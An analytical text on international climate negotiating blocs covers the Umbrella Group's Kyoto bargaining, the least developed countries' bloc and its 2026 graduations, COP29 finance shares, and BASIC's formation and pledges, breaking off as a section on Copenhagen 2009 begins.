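The Kyoto Protocol established emissions trading but left most of the rules for later. It said only that trading should be "supplemental" to action at home. The first formal talks after Kyoto, in June 1998, produced only a compilation of rival proposals from the EU, the United States, and the G77 and China (Carpenter, Davenport and colleagues, 1998). Governments gave themselves until the COP at The Hague in November 2000 to agree on the rules.

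At COP 6, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UNFCCC COP 6* (2000), the EU wanted a numerical limit on how much of its target a country could meet through the flexibility mechanisms. It also wanted a list of approved project types, mostly in energy, for the Clean Development Mechanism, under which industrialised countries earn credits by paying for reductions in developing ones. The Umbrella Group wanted simple rules, few restrictions, and credits for nuclear power and forestry projects.

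The EU had a reasonable environmental argument. If Japan pays a Russian factory to cut its emissions, total emissions are the same as if Japan had made the cut at home. But if Japan buys an allowance that Russia would never have used, Japan emits more and no other country emits less. In the terms of the worked example, the rule lowers the buyer's cost but also the benefit that everyone gets from the treaty. A country that cares a lot about that benefit may prefer a more expensive rule.

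The EU's position was also convenient, because the proposed limit would not have applied to the way its members shared their targets. Article 4 of the protocol allowed them to pool targets, so that some could emit more if others emitted less, and the EU insisted that this was not a flexibility mechanism. The United States objected, and wanted any penalty that restricted transfers of allowances to cover countries using Article 4 as well.

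The most visible dispute was over forests. Growing trees remove carbon from the air, so negotiators call them sinks. Many Umbrella Group members would ratify the protocol only if they could count additional land and forest activities towards their first targets. A country with large forests could then count the carbon they absorbed instead of making expensive emissions cuts, even though the trees would have absorbed some of that carbon anyway. The EU was wary of this, as were the G77 and China.

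Jan Pronk, the Dutch minister presiding over the conference, circulated a compromise on the second Thursday. It would have required countries to meet their commitments "primarily through domestic action", but set no numerical limit. Ministers then negotiated for almost 36 hours. The British deputy prime minister, John Prescott, apparently came close to brokering a deal between the EU and the United States, but other EU governments would not accept it. On Saturday 25 November, Pronk announced that the talks had failed, and the parties suspended the conference until the following year.

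The members of the Umbrella Group agreed on little besides trading. Norway wanted to restrict the use of sinks, and both Norway and New Zealand opposed credits for nuclear projects. On penalties for missing a target, the United States was closer to the EU than to its partners. It favoured legally binding consequences, with a country's excess emissions deducted from its next allowance at a penalty rate. Australia, Russia and Japan wanted non-binding consequences. Japan explained that its main trading partners were Asian countries without targets, so it had little to gain from penalties on other industrialised countries.

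Officials tried again in Ottawa that December. According to Egenhofer and Cornillie, Umbrella Group members vetoed different points there, and each was flexible on points that another vetoed. The United States and Canada cared most about sinks, and Japan and Australia about soft penalties. The EU then offered to negotiate on five issues without preconditions, but the group rejected any substantial wording on limits to trading or on who could take part, and the ministers' meeting planned for Oslo never took place.

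### What the EU conceded in 2001

At the end of March 2001, President George W. Bush's administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States had signed but never ratified. Days earlier, Egenhofer and Cornillie had written that there was no sign yet of a rejection.

The American exit greatly strengthened the bargaining position of the members that stayed. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, Russia for 17, Japan for 8.5, Canada for 3 and Australia for 2. Without the Americans, the protocol needed nearly all the other large industrialised emitters. Russia could block it alone, and Japan could block it with either Canada or Australia.

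The EU wanted the protocol to survive, and gave way on most of what it had refused at The Hague. Governments agreed the main points in Bonn in July 2001 and completed the rules in Marrakech in November:

- The EU dropped its numerical limit on trading. The final text says only that action at home must be a significant element of each country's effort.
- Countries could count carbon absorbed by managed forests, up to a separate ceiling for each. Japan's ceiling was worth almost 4 per cent of its 1990 emissions, which was more than half of its 6 per cent target. Russia obtained about 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year in Bonn, then held out for 33 million in Marrakech.
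- A country that missed its target would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. Pronk had proposed 1.5 to 1.75.

The Umbrella Group made some concessions too. Governments agreed not to use credits from nuclear projects, and they restricted forestry projects under the Clean Development Mechanism to planting trees, up to a low ceiling.

Most of these concessions worked like side payments, except that the EU accepted a weaker treaty instead of handing over money. While Russia was still deciding whether to ratify, IPPR, a British think tank, estimated that industrialised countries' emissions could end up as much as 9 per cent above 1990 levels, compared with an original aim of about 5 per cent below. That estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that countries use all the flexibility available, and much of the gap comes from the absence of the United States. IPPR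 still expected emissions to be lower than without the protocol.

The concessions were enough for Japan, Canada and eventually Russia, whose ratification in 2004 brought the protocol into force in February 2005. Australia stayed out until 2007 although it had one of the most generous targets, so the cost of meeting that target does not easily explain its refusal.

### Changes in membership since 2022

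After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an Australian official told a meeting of lead negotiators that the group's members were "not coordinating with Russia and Belarus at this time". Kazakhstan, a member with close ties to Moscow, did not endorse the statement. Climate Home News' *UN climate change negotiating bloc ejects Russia, condemning its invasion of Ukraine* calls the break an ejection, which is accurate in practice, although the group has no formal membership list. The break was unrelated to abatement costs or carbon markets. Russia remained a party to the convention and continued to take part in the talks.

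The secretariat's current list has 11 members: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Norway, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom had been on the other side at The Hague, as a member of the EU. It formally joined the Umbrella Group in 2023 because it had left the EU and needed a new group, not because its emissions had become more expensive to cut.

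The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. A party can give notice of withdrawal only after three years of membership, and the exit takes effect a year later. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, so it did not take effect until 4 November 2020. President Joe Biden reversed it, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice a second time in January 2025. The three years had already passed, so the exit took effect in January 2026.

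The United States is still a party to the convention, so it can take part in COP decisions and formally object to them. In January 2026, the administration announced that it would leave, which no country had done as of 2022, according to Climate Home News. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the exit is due in 2027. After that, the United States could attend COPs only as an observer, would lose its power to block consensus, and would no longer have to report its emissions under the convention.

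The exit would also make it harder to return. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement, as Biden did in 2021, would first have to bring the country back into the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough for that.

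## The least developed countries: a bloc defined by a UN poverty category

Unlike AOSIS and the Umbrella Group, the least developed countries (LDCs) took their membership from an existing UN list. The General Assembly approved the list in 1971, two decades before the climate convention, to direct aid and trade benefits to the poorest developing countries.

### Who is on the list

According to United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*, a country must agree to the label and meet three criteria before it can join:

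- **Income:** gross national income per person must average less than $1,088, the threshold in the 2024 review.
- **Human assets:** the country must score low on an index of health and education, which includes child and maternal mortality and adult literacy.
- **Economic and environmental vulnerability:** it must score high on an index that covers remoteness, dependence on agriculture and vulnerability to natural disasters.

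A UN expert committee reviews the list every three years. A country becomes eligible to leave, or "graduate", if it passes stricter thresholds on two of the three criteria at two reviews in a row. It can also qualify on income alone, at $3,918 per person.

The list began with 25 countries and, according to WTO (2026), has had 43 since Laos left on 24 November 2026. Of these, 32 are in Africa, seven in Asia, three in the Pacific and one, Haiti, in the Caribbean. These regional counts come from UN DESA (2025), the UN's economic and social department, and are adjusted for the latest departures. None of the criteria for listing measures a country's emissions or the cost of reducing them.

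### From a Geneva workshop to a fund

Under Article 4.9 of the convention, all parties must "take full account of the specific needs and special situations" of the LDCs when they provide funding and transfer technology. The article doesn't specify an amount or who should pay. The provision existed for several years before the LDCs had a bloc that could use it.

The LDCs were already working together in 2000, although the usual founding date for their group is 2001. They held a workshop in Geneva on 16 and 17 October 2000, and a few days later Vanuatu presented their draft work programme on behalf of the group, according to UNFCCC's *Application des paragraphes 8 et 9 de l'article 4 de la Convention* (2000). The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research organisation, says in *Providing on-demand legal, technical and strategic advice to the Least Developed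 Countries* that it helped senior negotiators create the group in 2001.

Only five LDCs had by then submitted a national communication, the report on emissions and climate policy due from every party to the convention. Article 12 lets LDCs submit their first one whenever they choose, so the others had broken no rule, but they lacked an established way to tell donors what they needed. The draft proposed national adaptation programmes of action, in which each country, advised by an expert group, would set out where it was vulnerable and what would help. It also proposed two funds, one to pay for computers, language courses and negotiation training, and the other to pay for carrying out the adaptation programmes.

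Several LDC delegates complained that the existing financial mechanism had been too slow to meet urgent needs. Other delegates thought new funding channels would duplicate old ones, and preferred to simplify the Global Environment Facility, which already handled the convention's money.

The LDCs got much of what they wanted at the Marrakech COP in November 2001. UNFCCC's *Chronology* lists a work programme, a Least Developed Countries Fund and an expert group to advise on the national adaptation programmes. The fund was a compromise, since it serves only LDCs but the Global Environment Facility runs it. It also came without a guaranteed sum, and donors decide how much to contribute. This may be because the LDCs could not threaten to stop the Kyoto Protocol from entering into force, as Russia could when it won its larger forest allowance at the same conference.

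Negotiating together also made up for small delegations. Andrei, Tenzing and colleagues (2016), in *A study of LDC capacity at the UNFCCC*, found from the official participant list that 19 of the 48 LDCs at the time sent fewer than six delegates to COP20 in 2014. The secretariat pays for three delegates per country, and some governments send no others. Some also rotate the places or use them to reward officials, so delegates often have to learn on the job. The study's interviews and questionnaires probably understate these problems, because they reached half of the 12 largest delegations but only seven of the 19 smallest.

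### Cheap cuts today and expensive limits later

An LDC with little industry looks like a pusher, because it is highly exposed to climate change and has few emissions to cut. In a profile of the group, Business Standard argues that deep emissions cuts do its members no economic harm and bring them long-term security.

That is true only of today's emissions. A binding limit could last for decades, and most LDCs hope to have far more industry, transport and electricity by then. If a country's emissions would otherwise grow by 6 per cent a year, they would double in about 12 years, and a freeze at today's level would by then amount to a cut of half. Most of the cost of a binding limit for an LDC could therefore be forgone growth, which would make the country an intermediate.

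The LDCs' exemption from Kyoto targets removed this risk, but they have since accepted their own goals. The vision the group launched in 2019 calls for net-zero emissions in all LDCs by 2050, according to IIED's *LDC 2050 Vision for a climate-resilient future*. A voluntary goal is much safer for a poor country than a binding target because the country faces no penalty if unexpected changes in growth or aid cause it to miss the goal.

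The members also face different costs. Angola, which chaired the group in 2015, is one of Africa's largest oil exporters, while Malawi, which has chaired it more recently, has no oil income to lose.

Poverty also makes countries more vulnerable to climate change, since the same drought does more damage in a country that can't afford irrigation or imported food. In November 2000, at the group's request, the COP stated in a resolution that widespread poverty limits the LDCs' capacity to adapt (UNFCCC's *Input to the Third United Nations Conference on the Least Developed Countries* (2000)). Money for adaptation can reduce the damage from droughts within a few years, whereas emissions cuts elsewhere take decades to make much difference. The LDCs therefore have good reason to centre their demands on adaptation finance, even though they also want other countries to cut emissions.

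### Where the LDCs and the islands differ

Seven states belong to both the LDC group and AOSIS: the Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Kiribati, Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste and Tuvalu. The overlap used to be larger and included Vanuatu, which spoke for the LDCs in 2000, and the Maldives, which chaired them in 2007 and 2008. Both countries had helped found AOSIS.

Both groups want to limit warming to 1.5°C. Burley (2015), in *A symbolic victory on 1.5 degrees for LDC Group in Paris*, counts the goal's place in the Paris Agreement as a success for the LDCs as well. But their priorities differ somewhat. Adaptation money is of little use to an atoll that disappears under the sea, so Tuvalu has to put the temperature limit first. Most LDCs are on the mainland of Africa or Asia, where that money can prevent a lot of harm by paying for irrigation, storm warnings and hardier crops.

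The LDCs and the small island states both benefit from a lower temperature, but they compete for money. If donors allocate it by income, the LDCs do well and richer islands such as Barbados get little, though these islands have a much stronger claim under allocation by vulnerability. The Green Climate Fund aims to spend half of its adaptation money on vulnerable countries, a category that includes LDCs, small islands and African states. The groups can therefore campaign together for a larger total and decide later how to divide it.

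They can also disagree about large developing countries. Both would benefit if China and India accepted strict obligations, but the LDCs have more reason to worry about the precedent, because a rule for countries with fast-growing emissions could one day apply to them. The LDCs also depend on the G77 and China for support on other issues. Still, their caution has not always prevailed. They supported the Copenhagen Accord in 2009 and later joined a loose coalition with the EU.

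### The dispute over shares at COP29

Governments met in Baku in November 2024 to agree on a new climate finance goal, and the question of how to share the money became hard to avoid. AOSIS dismissed an offer of $250 billion. A new draft on 23 November then proposed $300 billion a year by 2035, according to Climate Home News' *COP29 Bulletin Day 12*. Developing countries countered with $500 billion a year by 2030. Of the total, the LDCs wanted at least $220 billion a year, and the small islands wanted $39 billion.

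Together these minimum shares came to $259 billion, or 86 per cent of the sum offered. That would have left $41 billion for all other developing countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria, so those countries had good reason to oppose guaranteed shares. Even if the sum had been $500 billion, the two groups would have taken more than half.

The islands' request was much smaller in total but larger per person. The LDC group represents more than a billion people, so its share would have been less than $220 per person. AOSIS members have under 1 per cent of the world's population, or fewer than about 80 million people, so their share would have been at least $480 per person. The two groups could both have supported guaranteed shares and still disagreed about the formula.

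The draft guaranteed nothing to either group, and both walked out of the meeting. The LDCs also complained that nobody had consulted them on the text, according to ThePrint's *Tension boils over at COP29*. Jiwoh Abdulai, Sierra Leone's climate minister, said in The Brussels Times' *COP29* that they "wanted to send a signal" and did not intend to leave the conference for good.

Al Jazeera's *Developing nations say $300bn COP29 deal not enough after agreement* (2024) reports that governments agreed on $300 billion on Sunday. The final decision set no minimum share for the LDCs or the islands, and the total was no higher than in Saturday's draft, despite the walk-out.

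Ahead of COP30 the following year, the LDCs called on governments to triple adaptation finance by 2030, according to Adom Online's *Bonn Climate Talks*. Other developing countries could support this demand more easily because it did not reserve a share for anyone.

### Graduation in 2026

Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos were all due to leave the UN list on 24 November 2026, but only Laos did. On 29 October, the General Assembly gave Bangladesh and Nepal another three years, until 24 November 2029. Uruguay proposed the extension for the G77 and China, and no country opposed it, according to *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026).

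Bangladesh's scores were not the reason for its deferment. The table compares its 2024 review results, from Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* (2026), with those of Laos, from The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries* (2026).

| Criterion | Needed to graduate | Laos | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,306 or more | $2,503 | $2,684 |
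| Human assets index | 66 or more | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| Vulnerability index | 32 or less | 29.8 | 21.9 |

Bangladesh did better than Laos on every criterion, including vulnerability, even though much of Bangladesh is a low-lying river delta open to cyclones and Laos is landlocked. The vulnerability index is therefore a poor measure of climate exposure.

Trade explains the delay better. About 73 per cent of Bangladesh's exports benefit from LDC preferences, and after graduation they could face an average tariff of 12.5 per cent. Nepal's officials also feared losing duty-free access to foreign markets. Nepal's government also cited climate-related disasters and asked for predictable climate finance, according to Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* (2026). Laos has less to lose because other agreements keep many of its goods duty-free in Asia. Its garment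 makers may still face higher tariffs in the EU.

The UN Development Programme has warned that Laos may also lose access to climate money from the Least Developed Countries Fund and get worse terms on loans from Japan and South Korea, according to The Thaiger's *Laos becomes first Southeast Asian nation to leave LDC list* (2026). Some other support will continue for a while, including up to five years of help for exporters.

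The UNFCCC secretariat defines the climate bloc by the UN list of least developed countries. By that definition, Laos is no longer a member, while Bangladesh and Nepal remain members until at least 2029. The bloc might still let Laos attend its meetings, and Laos can speak through the G77 and China or the new group of landlocked developing countries.

Laos has less to gain from the bloc's demands now that it has left the list, because a guaranteed share for LDCs would go to other countries. Its exposure to warming and the cost of cutting its emissions did not change when it left. The UN category therefore creates some of the shared interest that holds the bloc together. By contrast, Cabo Verde, the Maldives, Samoa, Vanuatu, and São Tomé and Príncipe have all graduated from the LDC list but remain in AOSIS, since a higher income does not protect them from rising seas.

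Another 13 countries are on the path to graduation. If all of them left and no others joined, the bloc would shrink to 30 members, 26 of them African. It would lose Bangladesh, its most populous member, and would share only Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and Timor-Leste with AOSIS. The remaining members would probably care even more about finance reserved for the poorest countries, and the bloc would have fewer island states to argue for putting the temperature limit first.

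## BASIC: four large economies that did not want binding targets

In 2009, Brazil, South Africa, India and China already faced the prospect of a rule for fast-growing emitters, which the least developed countries had reason to worry might one day apply to them too. The Kyoto targets were due to expire in 2012, and industrialised countries wanted the largest developing economies to accept obligations after that. The four had very different incomes, energy supplies and abatement costs, but none had a target and all could expect other governments to ask for one. Shortly before the Copenhagen summit, they began to negotiate together as BASIC.

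In *The G-77, BASIC, and global climate governance*, Hochstetler traces this growing pressure to 2005, when the mostly rich G8 countries met the four and Mexico as the 13 largest emitters. The four had more influence in small meetings like this one than at a COP, but they also faced more pressure to cut their emissions because they could not shelter among the other exempt members of the G77 and China.

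The exemption from binding targets became harder to defend as emissions from China and India grew. China became the world's largest emitter in 2006, according to Happaerts and Bruyninckx (2013), in *Rising Powers in Global Climate Governance*. China and India together produced around 15 per cent of global emissions in the early 1990s and more than 34 per cent in 2012, so a treaty that exempted them would have covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

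### The Beijing meeting and its draft

China invited the other three to Beijing on 27 and 28 November 2009. Sudan, then chair of the G77 and China, also attended. The ministers amended a draft agreement prepared by China in a seven-hour session, according to a Times of India report that Achgut reposted. Denmark, the host of the coming summit, was circulating its own text, and the four wanted a rival draft ready.

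Their 11-page draft was called the "Copenhagen Accord", the same name as the very different deal that came out of the summit. Press accounts describe these main provisions:

- Industrialised countries would accept a second round of Kyoto targets, running from 2013 to 2020, and cut their emissions by more than 40 per cent from 1990 levels. An AFP report in the National Catholic Reporter explains that the draft multiplied the original 5 per cent by eight.
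- The United States, which had stayed out of Kyoto, would accept equally binding commitments. Vita's *Developing countries state their stance* adds that it could choose a base year other than 1990.
- Rich countries would make most of these cuts at home instead of paying for reductions in developing countries.
- Developing countries would choose their own "autonomous" actions, without international monitoring.
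- Industrialised countries could not impose carbon taxes on imports, as a bill then before the US Congress would have allowed.
- A new climate fund would answer to the convention's members. Rich countries preferred to use existing institutions.

Dialogue Earth's *The BASIC ‘Copenhagen Accord’ revealed* misstates the first of these provisions. It says that the United States and "all developing countries" would have had to commit to reductions under Kyoto, but "developing" is almost certainly a slip for "developed". The AFP report, Vita and BBC News' *Draft text divides climate summit* all assign the Kyoto cuts to industrialised countries. Dialogue Earth's summary also says that developing countries would choose actions that nobody else would monitor, which makes little sense if they had binding targets.

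The draft accepted a 2°C limit on warming but called development and the end of poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries, according to The Hindu. It also set a June 2010 deadline for the remaining work, so the four evidently did not expect a complete deal in Copenhagen.

This draft suited all four countries, whatever their abatement costs, because its binding cuts applied only to other countries, as with the exempt dragger in the worked example.

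The demand that rich countries cut at home is harder to explain, because the four earned money when rich countries paid for reductions abroad. Hochstetler found that China hosted 52 per cent of the Clean Development Mechanism projects that had produced credits by 2012, India 21.5 per cent, Brazil nearly 8 and South Africa 0.5. A limit on foreign credits would have reduced demand for these projects, although much stricter targets would have increased it. A country that expects a target of its own also has a reason not to sell its cheapest reductions, because it would then have to meet that target with more expensive ones.

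Poorer countries had less to gain from the text. Malini Mehra of the Centre for Social Markets, an Indian non-profit, told Dialogue Earth that the text was very weak on finance, particularly for the least developed countries.

### The plan to walk out

India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, told reporters in Beijing that the four would leave the summit together if anyone violated their non-negotiable terms. "Our entry and exit will be collective," he said. Around the time of UN talks in Bangkok that autumn, he had already told IANS, an Indian news agency, that India would walk out if industrialised countries tried to impose a legally binding cap on it.

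A joint threat was much more serious than India's threat alone. The four countries produced about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so an agreement without them would have achieved much less, and a COP president could hardly have overruled them.

It is less clear how firm the plan was. Ramesh is the main source for it, and he faced a parliament suspicious of concessions. Business Standard's *Pay for emission cuts* (2009) quotes a joint press release in which the four agree on a second Kyoto period, finance and technology, but the quoted passage contains no threat. The four ministers did walk out of a negotiating session on 14 December, apparently because they thought it was neglecting the second Kyoto period. Rediff's *Copenhagen* (2009) describes the walk-out as brief, and later that week the four countries' leaders negotiated the final accord with President Barack Obama.

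### Four different economies

The table compares the four economies around 2009. The emissions figures are rounded and cover only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. The incomes are adjusted for price differences and follow Hochstetler's 2012 comparison. The exposure ratings are rough judgements.

| | Brazil | South Africa | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per person (tonnes) | About 2 | 9–10 | 1–1.5 | 5–6 |
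| Income per person (Brazil = 100) | 100 | About 100 | About 33 | About 67 |
| Main source of emissions | Forest clearing | Coal | Coal, with a large share from farming | Coal |
| Cheapest reductions | Slowing deforestation | More efficient industry and buildings | More efficient power plants and appliances | Closing old coal plants, more efficient industry |
| Climate exposure | Medium: drought, crop losses | Medium to high: water shortages | High: heat, monsoon changes, coastal flooding | Medium to high: drought, coastal flooding |

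Brazil gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so its fossil fuel emissions are low. But Hochstetler groups it with South Africa as a high emitter per person, which is true only if one counts the carbon released by clearing forests. Those emissions are relatively cheap to reduce. The government has to police the forest and some farmers lose potential pasture, but no power plants need to be replaced. The annual loss of Amazon forest had already fallen by about three-quarters since 2004.

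South Africa generated nearly all its electricity from coal and also made motor fuel from it. Its economy was small for the amount it emitted, so deep cuts would have taken a large share of national income. China relied on coal too, but it was building so many factories and power stations that it could save a lot by making the new ones efficient. It could also close the worst of the old ones.

India used so little energy that it had few tonnes to cut. As with the least developed countries, the main cost to India of a binding cap would have been the growth it prevented. Just after the Beijing meeting, Ramesh stressed the contrast with China. He said that China emitted 2.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of output and India only 1, according to domain-b's *India to push for BASIC draft with China, Brazil and South Africa* (2009).

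Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's two variables would therefore put the four in different roles. Brazil could cut cheaply, which makes it a pusher or a bystander, depending on how one rates its exposure. India looks like an intermediate, because it was highly exposed and a cap would have been expensive. China and South Africa fall somewhere between intermediate and dragger. The theory would not predict a bloc from their economies alone, but the four shared an interest in one rule, the exemption of non-Annex I countries from binding targets.

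### The pledges of January 2010

The Copenhagen Accord invited countries to submit voluntary actions by 31 January 2010. A week before the deadline, ministers from the four countries met in New Delhi and promised to do so. Global Issues' *CLIMATE CHANGE* (2010) reports that they also stressed that the accord had no legal basis. They wanted to keep the Kyoto talks going on a separate track, because only the Kyoto Protocol bound rich countries to targets while exempting the four.

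| Country | Pledge for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Emissions 36.1–38.9 per cent below the projected level |
| South Africa | Emissions 34 per cent below the projected level, and 42 per cent below it in 2025, if it received finance, technology and other support |
| India | Emissions per unit of GDP 20–25 per cent below 2005, leaving out farming |
| China | Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP 40–45 per cent below 2005, plus targets for forests and for energy from non-fossil sources |

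The percentages are not directly comparable with Kyoto's absolute targets, such as Japan's 6 per cent below 1990, which limit a country's emissions to a fixed number of tonnes however fast its economy grows.

China and India promised to reduce emissions per unit of GDP (emissions intensity). Total emissions are intensity multiplied by GDP, so they can rise while intensity falls. If China's economy grew by 8 per cent a year from 2005 to 2020, it would become 3.2 times as large, and a 45 per cent cut in intensity would leave emissions about 74 per cent above their 2005 level. With that cut, total emissions would fall only if growth stayed below about 4 per cent a year. If India's economy grew by 7 per cent a year over the same period, a 25 per cent cut in intensity would leave its emissions about double their 2005 level.

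Brazil and South Africa promised percentage cuts from the emissions they projected if they took no new action. How much such a pledge lets a country emit depends on the projection, which the country usually makes itself. Brazil's government first projected emissions of about 2.7 billion tonnes in 2020, but a decree in December 2010 raised the projection to about 3.2 billion. The percentages stayed the same, so the pledge allowed about a fifth more emissions.

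Each country's choice of target fits its growth rate. Hochstetler notes that China and India had been growing very fast for a decade or more, while Brazil and South Africa were closer to the world average. An intensity target protects a fast-growing country from the main risk of an absolute target, because permitted emissions rise automatically if the economy grows faster than expected. China could also promise a bigger percentage cut in intensity than India because it started from a much higher level.

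Abatement costs explain the size of the pledges less well. Cutting emissions would be expensive for South Africa, yet President Jacob Zuma announced an ambitious target in Copenhagen. According to Hochstetler, his negotiators had expected that target to be their final offer, not their first. The target depended on foreign support, which would have acted as a side payment. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that Brazil did not need outside money to meet its pledge, and he offered to help pay for action elsewhere.

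### Why these four acted together

The simplest explanation is that the four wanted to protect their growth from binding limits, and their demands support it well. Their draft left them free to choose their own actions, and their later joint statements called for a global carbon budget that would leave developing countries room to grow. Karl Hallding and five colleagues, most of them at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), interviewed almost 100 policymakers, negotiators, researchers and campaigners for a report on the group. SEI's *BASIC alliance goes well beyond climate, reflects new dynamics* (2011) summarises their view that demands for binding targets and the four countries' growing weight in the world economy and foreign affairs brought the group together.

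But the threat of targets does not explain the group's membership. The G8 also singled out Mexico as a large emerging economy in 2005, yet Mexico never joined BASIC. It had left the G77 and China bloc when it entered the OECD, and it was already negotiating with Switzerland and South Korea in the Environmental Integrity Group. Indonesia belonged to the G77 and, like Brazil, had large emissions from deforestation, but it also stayed out of BASIC.

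The four also differed in how much they feared binding commitments. Hochstetler writes that South Africa had shown some willingness to accept them since the mid-2000s, and she judges that South Africa and Brazil were more ready to cut emissions than China and India.

Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote *Explaining the BASIC Coalition* after a workshop in Shanghai with participants from all four countries. The paper looks at what each member got out of the group. He argues that BASIC's main positions were ones China would have taken anyway: continuing the Kyoto Protocol, resisting broad outside checks on emissions, and keeping the sharp line between rich and poor countries. In his view, the other three members gave China political cover.

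On this account, India joined because it feared China would make a deal with the United States at its expense, and wanted to keep watch. Brazil wanted to look like a defender of Africa, partly to win support for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. South Africa got a place in the most important meetings. Levi thinks Brazil gave up real benefits, since almost any plausible agreement would have paid it to protect its forests.

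Some evidence supports the idea of cover. China wrote the first version of the Beijing draft. According to Dialogue Earth's *Ramesh speaks in Beijing*, Ramesh told foreign correspondents in May 2010 that China would have been completely isolated in Copenhagen without India's backing. He had an obvious interest in reminding China of India's help, but few people knew the talks better. *Together Alone* (Olsson, Atteridge and colleagues, 2010) also describes the group as a place where competing partners could watch each other.

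Levi's argument works better for monitoring than for binding targets. India, Brazil and South Africa had little reason of their own to resist outside checks, so their support for China on monitoring looks like a favour. But India had publicly objected to a legal cap before the Beijing meeting and needed no encouragement from China to do so.

Status may have mattered too. *Emerging powers in the climate change negotiations* (Hochstetler and Milkoreit, 2013) argues that the four saw themselves as emerging powers, individually and as a group, and that this helps explain their positions. Hochstetler cites surveys of people at the talks, in which the share who named the G77 as a leader fell from 27 per cent in 2008 to 19 per cent in 2010. More than 10 per cent named BASIC. It is doubtful that China gained standing from the group, because about half of those surveyed already saw it as a leader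 in 2008, before the group existed. South Africa, the smallest of the four economies, probably gained the most.

The members themselves preferred to talk about solidarity. They described BASIC as "anchored" in the G77 and China, and invited the larger group's representatives to nearly all their ministerial meetings. Whande notes in *The role of BASIC Countries in the Climate Change Negotiations after Copenhagen* that South Africa was part of a common African position, and that China had explored a common position with African governments before the summit. The four also backed other developing countries' demands for public money from rich countries.

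Their interests diverged over who received the money, as their share of Clean Development Mechanism projects shows. China said it would not compete with poorer countries for climate assistance, which met part of the objection. But small islands and least developed countries had also begun to ask the four to cut emissions, and solidarity did not protect them from the emissions of Chinese or Indian coal plants. Staying in the G77 still helped the four, because it made a demand that they accept targets look like a demand on all developing countries.

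Opposition to binding targets therefore explains the group's central demand, while status and mutual suspicion help explain who joined. China and India had stronger economic reasons to resist targets than Brazil and South Africa, whose gains were mostly diplomatic.

### From quarterly meetings to border charges

The four countries' environment ministers began meeting every quarter. They kept to a few shared demands and rarely tried to agree on everything. In November 2012, for example, they insisted that Kyoto remain a key part of the climate regime and that developed countries take the lead, according to Dialogue Earth's *Big developing countries harden position ahead of climate talks*.

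After the group's members split at the Durban COP in 2011 over their own obligations, Hochstetler doubted that it would keep a central role. Hallding's team thought that it might fade away, but considered it more likely to survive as a "firewall" that the four could use when they felt ambushed by rich countries. The second forecast has held up better. The group became less cohesive, but then coordinated more closely before the Paris summit of 2015. Its ministers held their 30th meeting in April 2021 (South African Government, *Joint Statement issued at the conclusion of the 30th BASIC Ministerial Meeting*, 2021), so they had averaged fewer than three meetings a year.

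The Beijing draft's demand about import taxes has become more important since then. The American bill with the import taxes never became law, but the EU has adopted its own carbon border charge. Since January 2026, the charge has applied to imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, based on the emissions from making them. Such a charge partly undoes an exemption from targets, because exporters face a cost for emissions that no treaty obliges their governments to limit.

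The four face different costs. South African and Indian metals tend to come from coal-powered plants, while Brazil's hydropower makes some of its exports much cleaner. But all of them object to a trading partner pricing their emissions, and the EU would keep the revenue. At the Baku COP in 2024, China asked on the group's behalf for a discussion of such trade measures. *India Reaffirms Commitment to Equity, Climate Justice and Multilateralism at CoP30* (High Commission of India, Pretoria, 2025) reports that a year later in Belém, India delivered BASIC's opening statement and called for the rejection of unilateral measures.

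India also spoke there for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a larger group that includes China and Saudi Arabia but not Brazil or South Africa. China and India can therefore negotiate through this group when they want weaker rules than Brazil and South Africa do.

Their national targets have moved apart as well:

| Country | Target for 2030 | Year for net-zero emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 53 per cent below 2005 | 2050 |
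| South Africa | 350–420 million tonnes | 2050 |
| India | Emissions per unit of GDP 45 per cent below 2005 | 2070 |
| China | Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP more than 65 per cent below 2005, with total carbon dioxide peaking before 2030 | 2060 |

Brazil and South Africa have replaced targets measured against projected emissions with absolute limits. China followed in September 2025, announcing that it would cut emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Its emissions in 2025 were growing slowly, if at all, so an absolute limit threatened much less of its economic growth than it would have in 2009. India, the poorest of the four, still expects its energy use to rise a great deal and has kept an intensity target for 2030. The Paris Agreement legally obliges all four to submit targets and report on them, but not to meet them.

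## Copenhagen 2009: how the blocs reached deadlock

Governments had made the Copenhagen conference, held from 7 to 19 December 2009, their deadline for deciding what would follow the first Kyoto targets. They had been negotiating for two years on two tracks. One dealt with new targets for the industrialised countries in the Kyoto Protocol. The other, under the convention, covered nearly everything else, including what the United States and the large developing countries would do. Just before the conference, the parties still disagreed about the future of the Kyoto Protocol and the legal form of a new regime (Rajamani, 2010).

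The table shows what the main groups wanted. It draws mostly on the speeches recorded in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009), but BASIC's row is based on its Beijing draft. A dash means the record contains no clear demand.

| Group | Legal form | Targets | Finance | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
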